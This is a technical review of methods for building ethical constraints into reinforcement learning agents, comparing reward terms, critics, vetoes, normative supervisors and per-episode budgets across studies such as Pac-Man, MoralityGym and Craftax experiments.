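Suppose each part of an agent learns values for its own reward, and the agent chooses actions by the sum of those values. If every part learns by Sarsa, their updates add up to the Sarsa update for the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the resulting policy is globally optimal.

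The limits of linear reward terms therefore apply here too, but separate critics can still have practical advantages. According to Russell and Zimdars, a separate part can sometimes use a much smaller description of the world. For example, a trespass critic could ignore the parcel's weight. People can also read the two values separately. With neural networks the equality is only approximate, because two networks make different errors than a single network would.

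The proof requires both critics to use the same policy and discount factor. If only the task critic discounts, distant task rewards shrink while a distant trespass still counts in full, which may change the agent's choice.

### Critics that assume different futures

Dropping the shared policy can cause a fault known as the illusion of control. It arises when each critic learns by ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will next take the action that critic rates highest. For example, the courier might have to choose at the depot between the fork and a bypass that is worth 7.5 and involves no trespass. The task critic rates the fork at 10, assuming the courier will cross the garden, and the ethical critic rates it at 0, assuming the courier will take the road. The sum is 10, so the courier heads for the fork. With w at 4, it then takes the road and earns 7, which is 0.5 less than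 it would have earned on the bypass.

The remedy is to update every critic using the action the whole agent takes. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) does this for Q-learning by updating each component with the next action that has the highest summed value. An action-value penalty added to ordinary Q-learning has the same fault as separate critics, because the garden's raw value of 10 still counts towards the fork's value even though the penalty stops the courier from crossing.

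Designers sometimes want the ethical critic to estimate violations on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which is how Jansen and colleagues define risk in their shield. The fork then has a risk of 0 and the lane a risk of 1. This assumption suits a veto that stays switched on, because the veto will enforce the later safe choices. A critic that instead evaluates a half-trained courier's current policy might give the fork a risk of 0.5, and a strict veto would then keep the courier away from the fork, even though it could have taken the road from there.

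### Vetoes, priorities and votes

With a shared policy and discount factor, a separate critic changes behaviour only if the agent combines the values non-linearly, for example with a threshold. With a limit of 0.5 expected violations per route, the courier takes the strip along the garden's edge, which it would not choose under any weighting of the values. A threshold also keeps the courier out of the garden however high the task return there rises.

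A priority order is also non-linear. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a plain sum of values can't express one directly, and transforms the values first so that their sum respects the priorities. A simple transformation of this kind replaces every unacceptable ethical value with minus infinity and every acceptable one with 0, so the sum rules out unacceptable actions regardless of their other values.

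Voting among several ethical critics can be linear or nonlinear. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) train one critic for each moral theory the designers find plausible, and give each theory a credence, the degree of belief in it. The theories have no common unit, so adding their raw values would favour whichever theory had the largest numbers. Their variance voting instead multiplies each critic's values by C/σ, where C is the theory's credence and σ is the typical spread of the critic's values, and adds the results. Once the spreads settle, the weights are fixed, and Ecoffet and Lehman point out that learning this weighted sum is equivalent to learning from one summed reward, so the method is a way of choosing w.

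Weights that depend on the spread of a theory's scores can be changed by adding an option that every theory ranks last. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it hits one person instead of X people. Diverting scores −1 under both theories. Not diverting scores −X under utilitarianism, which counts harms, and 0 under deontology, which here penalizes harm the agent causes itself. If the designers apply the method to this decision alone, with X at 5, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 50%. Adding a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology raises the required credence to about 89%. Both theories rank this action last, but it enlarges the utilitarian spread far more. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents shifted in the same direction.

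Their alternative, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to spend strategically instead of combining the theories in a fixed weighted sum. The doomsday action didn't affect it. But in a problem where diverting the trolley was a sensible compromise between two extreme options, it almost always chose the extreme option preferred by the theory with the higher credence. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, so these results illustrate the mechanisms but don't measure how often they fail.

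### Conservative safety critics

A veto relies on its critic's estimates, which are poor early in training. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Besides fitting the observed failures, the training raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. As a result, the critic assigns a high risk to actions that the policy favours but the agent has seldom tried.

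Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the estimated risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the permitted failure probability and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. If the action fails the test, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If nothing passes, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.03 and V at 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If V exceeds χ the threshold becomes negative, so no genuine probability can pass and the agent always uses the fallback.

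Their main theorem says that, with high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in V and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term is the policy-change allowance from constrained policy optimization, with ε_C in place of ε. Overestimation tightens the bound, but at the settings used earlier for that method, the average overestimate would have to be 14 to cancel the last term, and a real risk can't exceed 1.

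In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ to 0, failures still occurred, mainly because the critic made errors early on.

### How an actor finds a critic's errors

An actor trained against a critic looks for actions that the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Suppose that each of 20 private gardens offers a courier the same shortcut, and that the critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each one. A courier that tries them all has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that the critic approves, and it then uses that garden every day. The critic's accuracy on random cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases the actor selects.

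With continuous actions, such as steering angles, many actor-critic methods search more directly by calculating which small change in the action would raise the critic's estimate and adjusting the actor accordingly. This calculation can't distinguish a real improvement from an error in the critic.

Conservative training counters this by raising the estimated risk of the actions the actor has begun to favour. Further experience also helps if the violation detector reports trespasses in the open garden, because each one gives the critic a new example. If the detector misses them as well, the critic becomes more confident that the garden is harmless. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume that the environment reliably signals failure, which is reasonable for a robot that falls over but less so for most ethical norms. Once engineers freeze the critic for use, it can't correct either kind of error.

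### Virtue as closeness to a preferred policy

The penalty for distance from a virtuous template, which Ghasemi and Crowley include in their roadmap for virtuous agents, comes from affinity-based reinforcement learning. This method maximises

J = E[R] − κL

where R is the task return, κ is a weight and L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a preferred policy π₀.

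If π₀ always takes the road and the courier crosses the garden with probability p, then L is p² and

J = 7 + 3p − κp²

For κ above 1.5, the best choice is p = 3/(2κ). The courier trespasses on 10% of trips when κ is 15 and on 1% when κ is 150. No finite weight brings the rate to zero. Ghasemi and Crowley report a similar pattern from the original experiment, which used a role-playing environment inspired by the game *Papers, Please*. The virtuous action became more frequent as the weight rose, and its frequency approached its frequency under π₀.

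The argument for this approach comes from virtue ethics, which judges character before rules or outcomes. On this account, a virtue is a stable disposition that an agent acquires through practice and keeps when incentives, partners or contexts change. The proposed test is to reverse the incentives or swap the agent's partners and check whether the behaviour persists. The preferred policy lets designers state a disposition openly and revise it as norms change. It doesn't have to solve the task, and it could come from imperfect examples of human conduct.

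The formula only partly supports the claim of stability. If the garden's advantage over the road doubles from 3 to 6 during training, a courier with κ at 15 trespasses on 20% of trips, up from 10%. At an advantage of 30, it trespasses on every trip. A reward penalty of 30 also stops working at an advantage of 30, but below that level a courier fully trained with the penalty would not trespass at all. A policy frozen after training does not change when rewards change, but this is also true of a frozen policy without virtues.

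Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether such methods can avoid reducing ethics to a single scalar reward. The affinity penalty does differ from an ordinary reward term, which penalizes every trespass equally. The marginal penalty for trespassing is 2κp, which rises with how often the courier already trespasses. But the agent still trades virtue against task return in one total, and κ sets their relative weight.

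Ghasemi and Crowley accept that π₀ is hard to construct for complex tasks, that results are sensitive to the combination of κ and π₀, and that the original experiment had a single agent in a highly simplified world. They propose changing κ on a schedule and applying the penalty only to selected actions, but don't test either idea. A squared distance also penalises deviations from π₀ in both directions. If π₀ allows a 5% chance of crossing the garden to cover emergencies, a courier that never crosses incurs a penalty for being too careful, while one that crosses on a random 5% of trips incurs none.

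To fix this, designers would have to make π₀ depend on whether there is an emergency, and so decide in advance what a good courier would do in each situation. Many virtue ethicists regard that judgement as the main part of virtue. They also expect a virtuous person to act for the right reasons, but a courier can match π₀ exactly without representing any reason for staying out of the garden.

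## Experiments that test one placement at a time

Many theorems about placements assume an optimal policy or an accurate model of the environment. Experiments can show what happens without those assumptions, but most researchers have tested only one placement in their own environment.

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for papers on reinforcement learning and machine ethics published before 4 January 2024. They sorted the relevant papers by the component of the agent that each one modified:

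| Component modified | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 22 |
| Policy | 8 |
| Value function | 3 |
| Objective function | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

These 39 entries represent 35 papers, because four papers appear in two rows each. The total number of papers in the review is unclear, since its 2024 text gives 62 in the introduction and 48 where it describes the selection process.

The table gives a fair idea of how common reward terms are but a poor idea of how common masks and filters are, because it has no row for them. It lists papers that change the action space under "other" and omits an article by Neufeld and colleagues on a Pac-Man agent with ethical rules, though the review discusses that article elsewhere. The search also required a phrase such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment", so it could miss papers on shields, which often use neither.

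The only widely adopted kind of test was the fair sharing of resources among several agents, which seven papers used. Ten papers tested route-finding in an environment with conflicting goals or values, but four of those came from the team behind the public civility game. Only two papers used what the review calls moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market.

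Most studies compare their method only with a baseline that has no ethical requirements, so combining their results can't show which placement works best. If a reward term removes 80% of violations in one game and a mask removes 99% in another, the difference may come from the games, the detectors or the time spent on tuning, and neither study's data can separate these causes.

### Rewards learned from human behaviour

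Wu and Lin's *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* was an early attempt to spare designers the work of listing norms. It assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. An action people almost never take in some situation is then probably wrong, and one they nearly always take is probably a duty.

The method first estimates a human policy from recorded behaviour. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the human one in the present state. The extra reward for an action is

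- −c_n·D if people almost never take the action and the agent favours it more than they do
- +c_p·D if people usually take the action and the agent favours it less than they do
- 0 otherwise

where the designer chooses the scales c_n and c_p. This penalty shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose people at the courier's fork choose the garden on 2% of trips. While the courier chooses it on 90%, D is about 3.2. Once the courier has cut its rate to 5%, D is about 0.02, so the penalty has almost vanished, but the garden is still worth 3 more than the road. As with the affinity penalty for distance from a virtuous policy, the courier may settle on trespassing some of the time.

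Wu and Lin tested the idea with Sarsa agents on three small tasks. In one, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happens to the babies. There are 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot has many ways to behave well without losing task reward. The agent with ethics shaping comforted more crying babies and hurt fewer quiet ones than the agent without it. It also comforted more crying babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it had learned from, because it planned its route while they reacted only to babies next to them.

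In the second task, a car learned to hit noticeably fewer injured cats, with no clear change in collisions or total reward. In the third, it picked up more confused elderly people from the road but earned slightly less reward.

The "human" data in all three tasks were synthetic. Wu and Lin generated them with random movements that followed ethical rules, then measured whether the agent followed the same rules. The results show that an agent can recover a rule from behaviour generated with that rule. The experiments don't test whether real behaviour is ethical enough to learn from, or whether rarity is a good sign of wrongdoing. For example, if people seldom pick up litter, the method could penalize an agent that does so more often.

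In 2021 Chaput and colleagues used separate judging agents to evaluate the ethics of the learning agents' behaviour and supply their reward. They tested this design in the electricity-grid simulation, a more realistic setting than most. In AJAR, which followed in 2023, the judging agents weigh arguments to determine the reward. People can read those arguments, but the learner receives only a number, so the arguments explain the reward and not the policy learned from it.

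### Rewards learned from human ratings

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) also put ethics in the reward. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, they trained an agent to take over a vehicle when braking can no longer prevent a crash. The agent can keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, encoded each as 40 numbers, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a single decision, so the agent never has to consider later consequences.

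In the main version, basic safety rules make up 30% of the weight in the reward, and a reward model makes up the other 70%. The reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices about which of two manoeuvres is more ethical. The researchers then scored the agent against two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, while the Kantian answer, as they define it, is always to keep course. A program that ignored the scenario could therefore get every Kantian answer right. Mbrice and colleagues use the Kantian version only to check that their training software works.

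The utilitarian agent chose correctly in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of the full set of 200 scenarios. When the researchers removed the human ratings and trained the agent directly on a reward from the environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That figure probably comes from a different measurement, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40. A peak during training also can't be fairly compared with a final score.

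Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the agent faithfully learned this preference. But the agent's behaviour may instead reflect noise in the ratings. A preference for self-sacrifice wouldn't explain why the agent sometimes swerved right but never left. There were only two raters, and the researchers describe the reward model as overfitting, meaning that it learned accidents of a small sample. Both versions of the agent have their ethical requirements in the reward, and the experiment changed the source of the ethical score, so it provides evidence about violation detectors rather than placements.

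### One text classifier in the reward or the choice

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tried two placements with the same detector, neither of which is a value-function prior, despite the title. The detector is a text classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. For a sentence describing an action, the classifier gives a score N for how normative the action is, meaning how well it conforms to social expectations, and a score M for how non-normative it is.

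| Agent | Where the scores enter |
|---|---|
| GG-pos | Task reward × N |
| GG-mix | Task reward × (N − M) |
| GG-shaped | The actor's score for each action × (N − M), with the task reward unchanged |

GG-pos and GG-mix change the reward, while GG-shaped changes which action the agent chooses. GG-shaped works like the soft filters described earlier, but it applies during training as well as in use.

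The researchers built three text-based worlds and trained each agent five times per world. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The shortest solution involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers, and an agent with no ethics learned to prefer it. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the longer, peaceful route, and GG-shaped took it more than half the time.

The order reversed in a post office where a clerk has to stamp forms. Each time the clerk stops to help someone, it loses the reward for one form. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped. GG-shaped was two to six times as normative as the others on the researchers' measure, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

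The formulas suggest that this result reflects faults in GG-pos, GG-mix and GG-shaped more than a general advantage of filters over reward terms when kindness comes at the expense of the task. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by a classifier score still gives zero, so GG-pos and GG-mix had no ethical incentive to help. An ordinary reward term would have given them one, because it adds a bonus. GG-shaped multiplies the actor's scores by the classifier's verdict, which reverses the verdict's effect when the scores are negative. If the actor gives two actions −2 each, and N − M is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, the approved action ends up with −1 and the disapproved one with +1.

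The third environment is a playground where a child gets ready for a game. GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions there about 40% of the time. But the researchers count as normative any action that is neither needed for the task nor certain to make it fail, which would include annoying a teammate.

Mistakes by the classifier affected both placements. On average it rated "make fun of others" as more normative than not, by 0.324 to 0.202, and "shoot robbers" by 0.324 to 0.289. It rated "go south" as non-normative. Crowd workers had described each action in their own words, and with one of three sets of descriptions GG-mix learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions in the superhero world. The classifier dates from 2019, so its errors don't show how well current language models would do the job.

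### Switching between two policies

A 2019 design by Noothigattu and colleagues trains one policy to perform the task and another to follow a norm learned from human demonstrations. At each step, a contextual bandit, a simple learner that chooses among a few options according to the situation, selects which policy controls the agent. An observer can see which policy made each move. The design doesn't guarantee compliance, though, because the bandit can give control to the task policy exactly when violating the norm would earn more reward.

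They tested it in the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts scared for a while, and the player can then eat them for extra points. In "vegan Pac-Man", eating ghosts counts as unethical, so following the norm means giving up points. Neufeld's team used the same test but changed the maze and the agents, so the two teams' scores are not comparable.

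### A norm reasoner as a supervisor

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a normative supervisor, a separate program that reasons about norms while the agent acts and removes forbidden actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld used the same reasoner to penalize the agent during training. She tested both uses in the same games with the same norms, which isolates the effect of placement better than the other studies here do.

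The reasoner uses defeasible deontic logic, a form of deontic logic in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions. It has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. For instance, turning right counts as proceeding.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. A driver at a red light is forbidden to proceed, but exceptions are possible.
- A defeater blocks a conclusion without establishing another. The permission to turn right at a red light when it is safe works in this way.

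Suppose a car at a red light is about to turn right. The turn counts as proceeding, so the defeasible rule forbids it. If nothing is nearby, the defeater blocks the prohibition and the car may turn. If a cyclist is half a metre away, the turn is unsafe under another rule, which counts moving within a metre of another object as unsafe. The permission then doesn't apply, and the prohibition stands. When two rules conflict, a priority order can determine which prevails. Such exceptions are awkward to express in ordinary logic, where new information can't overturn a conclusion already drawn.

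At each step of a game, the supervisor does the following:

1. It turns the present state into a list of facts, such as the positions of the ghosts.
2. It adds the norms and a rule that the agent can take only one action at a time. An obligation to take one action therefore forbids all the others.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q value among the rest.
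5. If every action is forbidden, a "lesser evil" module scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates. The agent may then choose only among the least bad actions.

The last step ensures that the agent always has an action to take, but it needs a sensible way to measure violations. If the module only counted broken norms, it would choose one serious offence over two trivial ones.

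The supervisor needs only the facts that hold in the present state, not a model of what happens next. This makes it easier to build than a shield, but it can't detect a trap in advance. Neufeld gives the example of a vehicle on a road that runs into private property. The supervisor stops the vehicle at the boundary, and the vehicle has to turn back and find a route it could have taken from the start.

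### The same reasoner as a source of penalties

To use the reasoner in training, Neufeld defined a second reward that is −1 whenever the theorem prover shows that the agent's action was forbidden and 0 otherwise. This is simpler because the program only has to check one action instead of listing the permitted ones. The agent learns a separate Q function for this reward. One version chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two Q values, and the other gives compliance strict priority.

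Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Doubling it doubles every policy's compliance value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With the weighted sum, the weight must still be chosen to suit the penalty, because the courier takes the road only if the product of the two exceeds 3.

### What changed with the placement

The first tests used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The reasoner therefore had to derive the ban on eating ghosts from a more abstract duty. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and gained 200 for eating the ghost. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. Both versions of the penalty agent produced identical results.

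| Training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | On | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With penalties | Off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| With penalties | On | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor to an agent trained only for the task stopped it from eating ghosts but made it play much worse, a known weakness of filters added after training. Its average score fell by about 416 points. About 170 of those were points it would have earned by eating ghosts, and most of the rest came from losing more games.

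The penalties, by contrast, reduced the score by only 8 points but left about one violation in every seven games. Adding the supervisor to this agent removed all but one of those violations, an accident in which Pac-Man ran into a ghost just as he ate the power pellet. The score also rose. Since both measures improved, training with penalties alone had stopped short of the optimum that the theorems describe.

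Neufeld also tried a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one. This maze has too many positions for a table of Q values, so the agent estimated the values from a few features of the state, such as how many ghosts were within one step. After 300 training games, Neufeld again ran 1,000 test games. She then added a norm that permits eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The table gives the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games, blue first, then orange.

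| Agent | Both ghosts protected | Blue ghost permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, supervisor off | 823 / 846 | – |
| Task reward only, supervisor on | 2 / 41 | 831 / 0 |
| Penalties, supervisor off | 19 / 15 | 18 / 17 |
| Penalties, supervisor off, separate features for each colour | – | 813 / 20 |
| Penalties, supervisor on | 0 / 21 | – |

The supervisor no longer damaged the play of the agent trained only for the task, which won 91% of its games with or without supervision. This may be because an agent that relies on general features copes better when forced into an unfamiliar position. The supervisor didn't prevent every violation, because Pac-Man could get trapped between two scared ghosts and have to eat one.

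With both ghosts protected, the penalty agent ate 34 ghosts and the supervised task agent ate 43. Neufeld takes this as evidence that penalties are more effective here, since an agent trained with them can learn to avoid traps. The explanation is plausible, but a gap of nine ghosts in 1,000 games is about what chance alone would produce. Neufeld also does not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs, which would matter more than the number of test games.

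The permission had a much clearer effect. With the supervisor on, the task agent ate blue ghosts freely and left the orange ones alone. The penalty agent's behaviour didn't change, because its features didn't distinguish the two colours. It could follow the new norm only after Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each ghost, and even then it ate 20 orange ones. The supervisor applies the norms directly to the facts, whereas a penalty depends on what the agent can represent. A designer who changes the norms of a penalty agent may therefore have to change its features as well as retrain it.

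The version that gave compliance strict priority failed in the larger maze. Pac-Man stayed at his starting point, which removed any risk of breaking a norm but also made winning impossible.

The penalties also did not reflect the supervisor's grading of violations, since they are the same for every forbidden action. Suppose the courier must take the road, but if it doesn't, it must ring the garden owner's bell. The obligation to take the road forbids every other action, so the courier incurs the same penalty whether it rings the bell or does nothing, and has no ethical reason to ring.

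A conflict between norms causes the reverse problem. If a parent speeds to get a dying child to hospital, the duty to the child overrides the speed limit and the reasoner reports no violation. That seems right when the emergency is nobody's fault, but an agent that creates such conflicts through its own earlier choices also incurs no penalty, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the normative system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without the supervisor's help.

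## Experiments that compare placements in the same environment

Besides Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments, three larger studies each compare several methods in the same environment. One uses trolley problems, one a survival game and one text adventures. None of the three tests a shield, but several smaller experiments do.

### Ranked norms in trolley problems

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds based on variations of the trolley problem. The agent has to walk to a goal while trolleys run along tracks towards people, animals or robots. It can move, stay put, or interact with whatever is next to it, which switches a lever or pushes a character one square. It earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 100 if it is harmed, and loses a small amount for each step. Harm to anyone else does not affect the task reward.

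The moral requirements come from a morality chain, a list of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm gives a policy a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. The morality metric is a weighted average of these scores. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has the weight

w = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. With β at 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200.

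In one scenario five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it switches the lever, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. One norm forbids harming anyone by pushing, and the other asks the agent to minimise deaths, with a score of 1 minus a fifth of the number of deaths. The metric then depends heavily on which norm ranks first:

| Choice | Deaths | Ban on pushing first | Minimising deaths first |
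|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scores in both columns put the choices in the right order. But when the ban on pushing ranks first, saving two lives adds only 0.002 to the score, so a reader can barely tell from a score near 1 whether the agent followed the lower-ranked norm.

Rosen and colleagues used four chains. The utility chain puts minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. For each kind of character, the dual-process chain ranks a ban on personally harming it above minimising harm to it. The other two add the agent's own safety as a low priority.

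They trained four agents and compared them with a policy that acts at random. All four use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes a policy in small steps, or its relative CPO. One PPO agent learns from the task reward only. Another has a reward term that deducts 50 times the moral cost, and a third uses a Lagrangian multiplier. CPO and the Lagrangian agent both have a cost limit of 0. These are four of the 14 combinations of chain and scenario for which Rosen and colleagues report scores:

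| Scenario (chain) | Reward term | CPO | Lagrangian | Task reward only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwitchStandard (utility) | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Switch7 (utility) | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| PushStandard (dual-process) | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice (dual-process with agent safety) | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

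The agent with the reward term scored highest in all 14.

### How much the trolley results prove

The moral cost used in training has the same norms and weights as the metric that scores the finished agents. A high score therefore shows that PPO can optimise something close to the metric. The study has no second measure of violations, so it can't detect whether the agent exploited a gap in the norms. CPO and the Lagrangian agent were trained with the same cost, so its similarity to the metric doesn't explain why the agent with the reward term outperformed them.

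The software might explain some of the differences between the agents' scores. Rosen and colleagues took their PPO code from one library and their CPO and Lagrangian code from another, with different learning rates, batch sizes and normalisation. The settings for the second library also list a Gaussian actor, which is designed for continuous actions such as steering angles, although these games have six separate actions. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two PPO agents that share a library. In SwitchStandard, adding the reward term to PPO raised the score from 0.037 to 0.935.

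CPO and the Lagrangian agent have the same placement and the same limit, yet they differ by 0.866 in SwitchStandard, while CPO is only 0.045 behind the reward term. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered far more here than the choice between a reward term and a constraint. The Lagrangian agent did worse than the agent with no ethical requirement in six of the 14 combinations, and matched it to three decimal places in four more. A properly working multiplier should have done better. The limit may be part of the problem, because a cost of zero may be unattainable in a dilemma where every choice harms somebody.

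The random policy beat the Lagrangian agent in 13 of the 14 combinations and beat CPO in two. It scored 0.955 in PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice, which shows that a policy with no moral understanding can score almost perfectly on this metric. The norm against pushing people doesn't fully explain that score, because the random policy still scored 0.797 in the same scenario under a chain without the norm. Moving at random seems to prevent much of the harm in that layout.

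The published result tables contain no task returns, so it is impossible to tell how much task performance the agents gave up for their moral scores. Some indirect evidence comes from the tests where the chain included the agent's own safety. Agents trained with the reward term or CPO protected humans almost perfectly but scored poorly on protecting themselves. An agent would not accept a loss of 100 for being harmed to avoid a single deduction of 50 for harm to others. The self-sacrifice suggests that the agent is penalized again at each later step for harm to others, as the published cost formula allows. The real weight on ethics would then be much larger than 50.

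Penalties can also fail badly. In *NormGym* (2026), agents have to infer a hidden norm using public signals about sanctions. Without penalties, a Q-learning agent with a neural network completed its task in every episode on a familiar layout, but it also complied with the norm in only 6.7% of episodes. When the researchers added penalties of 20 for each violation and 5 for each collision, task success fell to 10.7%, and the share of episodes with both success and compliance rose only to 8.0%. This resembles the courier that stays at the depot because it can't tell which trips will bring a penalty. The experiment added both penalties at once, so it can't show which of them caused the drop in task success.

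### A violation budget for each episode

Craftax is an open-ended survival game in which an agent gathers resources and works its way up a tree of technologies. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a preprint from August 2026, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley added three dilemmas to it:

- In No Killing, the agent can get easy food by killing cows, bats and snails, and each kill is a violation. It can farm instead.
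- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five squares away is a violation.

They compared four training methods. The first deducts 10 for each violation, and two of its three versions also end the episode after the first or the fourth violation. The second adds the game reward and the penalty with a fixed weight, for which they tried five values. The third is a Lagrangian constraint on the average number of violations per episode, with limits from 0.5 to 4. The fourth is a utility that judges each episode by its own totals:

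u = g·R − c·v, where g = 1/(1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v)))

R is the game score, v is the number of violations, k is the number of violations the designers will tolerate, and c is a small penalty for each violation. The factor g is almost 1 while v stays within k and almost 0 once v exceeds k.

Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill adds about 2.5 points to the game score. With a budget of one and a charge of 1, an agent that can score 34 without killing faces these options:

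| Kills | Game score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 39 | −1.9 |

The agent does best with exactly one kill per episode, since a second makes the episode worthless. An episode with no kills can't compensate for one with two, because the agent maximises the average utility of its episodes rather than the utility of their average outcome.

To train the agent, Singh and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in utility, so the rewards add up to the utility of the finished episode. An agent with 30 points and one kill has a utility of 28.9, and a second kill brings a reward of about −31. The agent's observations include its running totals, which show how close it is to the budget. The method places the requirement in a reward term with memory, like the squared penalty that made the courier choose the strip beside the garden.

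### Equal averages and different worst cases

An agent trained on the game reward alone averaged 37.1 points in No Killing. The agents that almost never killed averaged between 30.9 and 31.9, regardless of training method. The methods also followed roughly the same curve of mean return against mean violations in the less strict settings, as the theory predicts. Singh and colleagues point out that a method well above the curve would have been a sign that they had tuned the others badly.

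The worst episodes do differ. For No Killing, they compared three agents with similar returns over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted reward, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

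The first agent exceeded its budget in about ten episodes, compared with about 31 for the Lagrangian agent and 330 for the weighted one. The weighted agent also earned about a point more, so some of its extra kills may reflect a different position on the shared curve. The Lagrangian agent's limit applied only to its average, and its training did not require it to avoid a second kill in the same episode. So these results mostly confirm that agents pursue the objective they receive. They also show that ordinary training can make an agent respect a per-episode budget in a complicated game, which the theory didn't guarantee.

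An agent can stay within the budget without behaving well. The designers set the penalty for a permitted kill below the kill's value to the agent so that the agent would use its allowance. They also trained a strict version with no allowance, which averaged 30.9 points.

The per-episode agent's observations included running totals, which might have helped it independently of its utility. To test this, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to an agent with an ordinary weighted reward. It averaged 32.5 points, and its worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.12 kills. A weighted agent without the totals had similar averages of 32.9 points and 1.18 kills, so the extra information alone made little difference. However, the control agent settled at a lower return than the per-episode agent, so the experiment doesn't compare them at equal returns.

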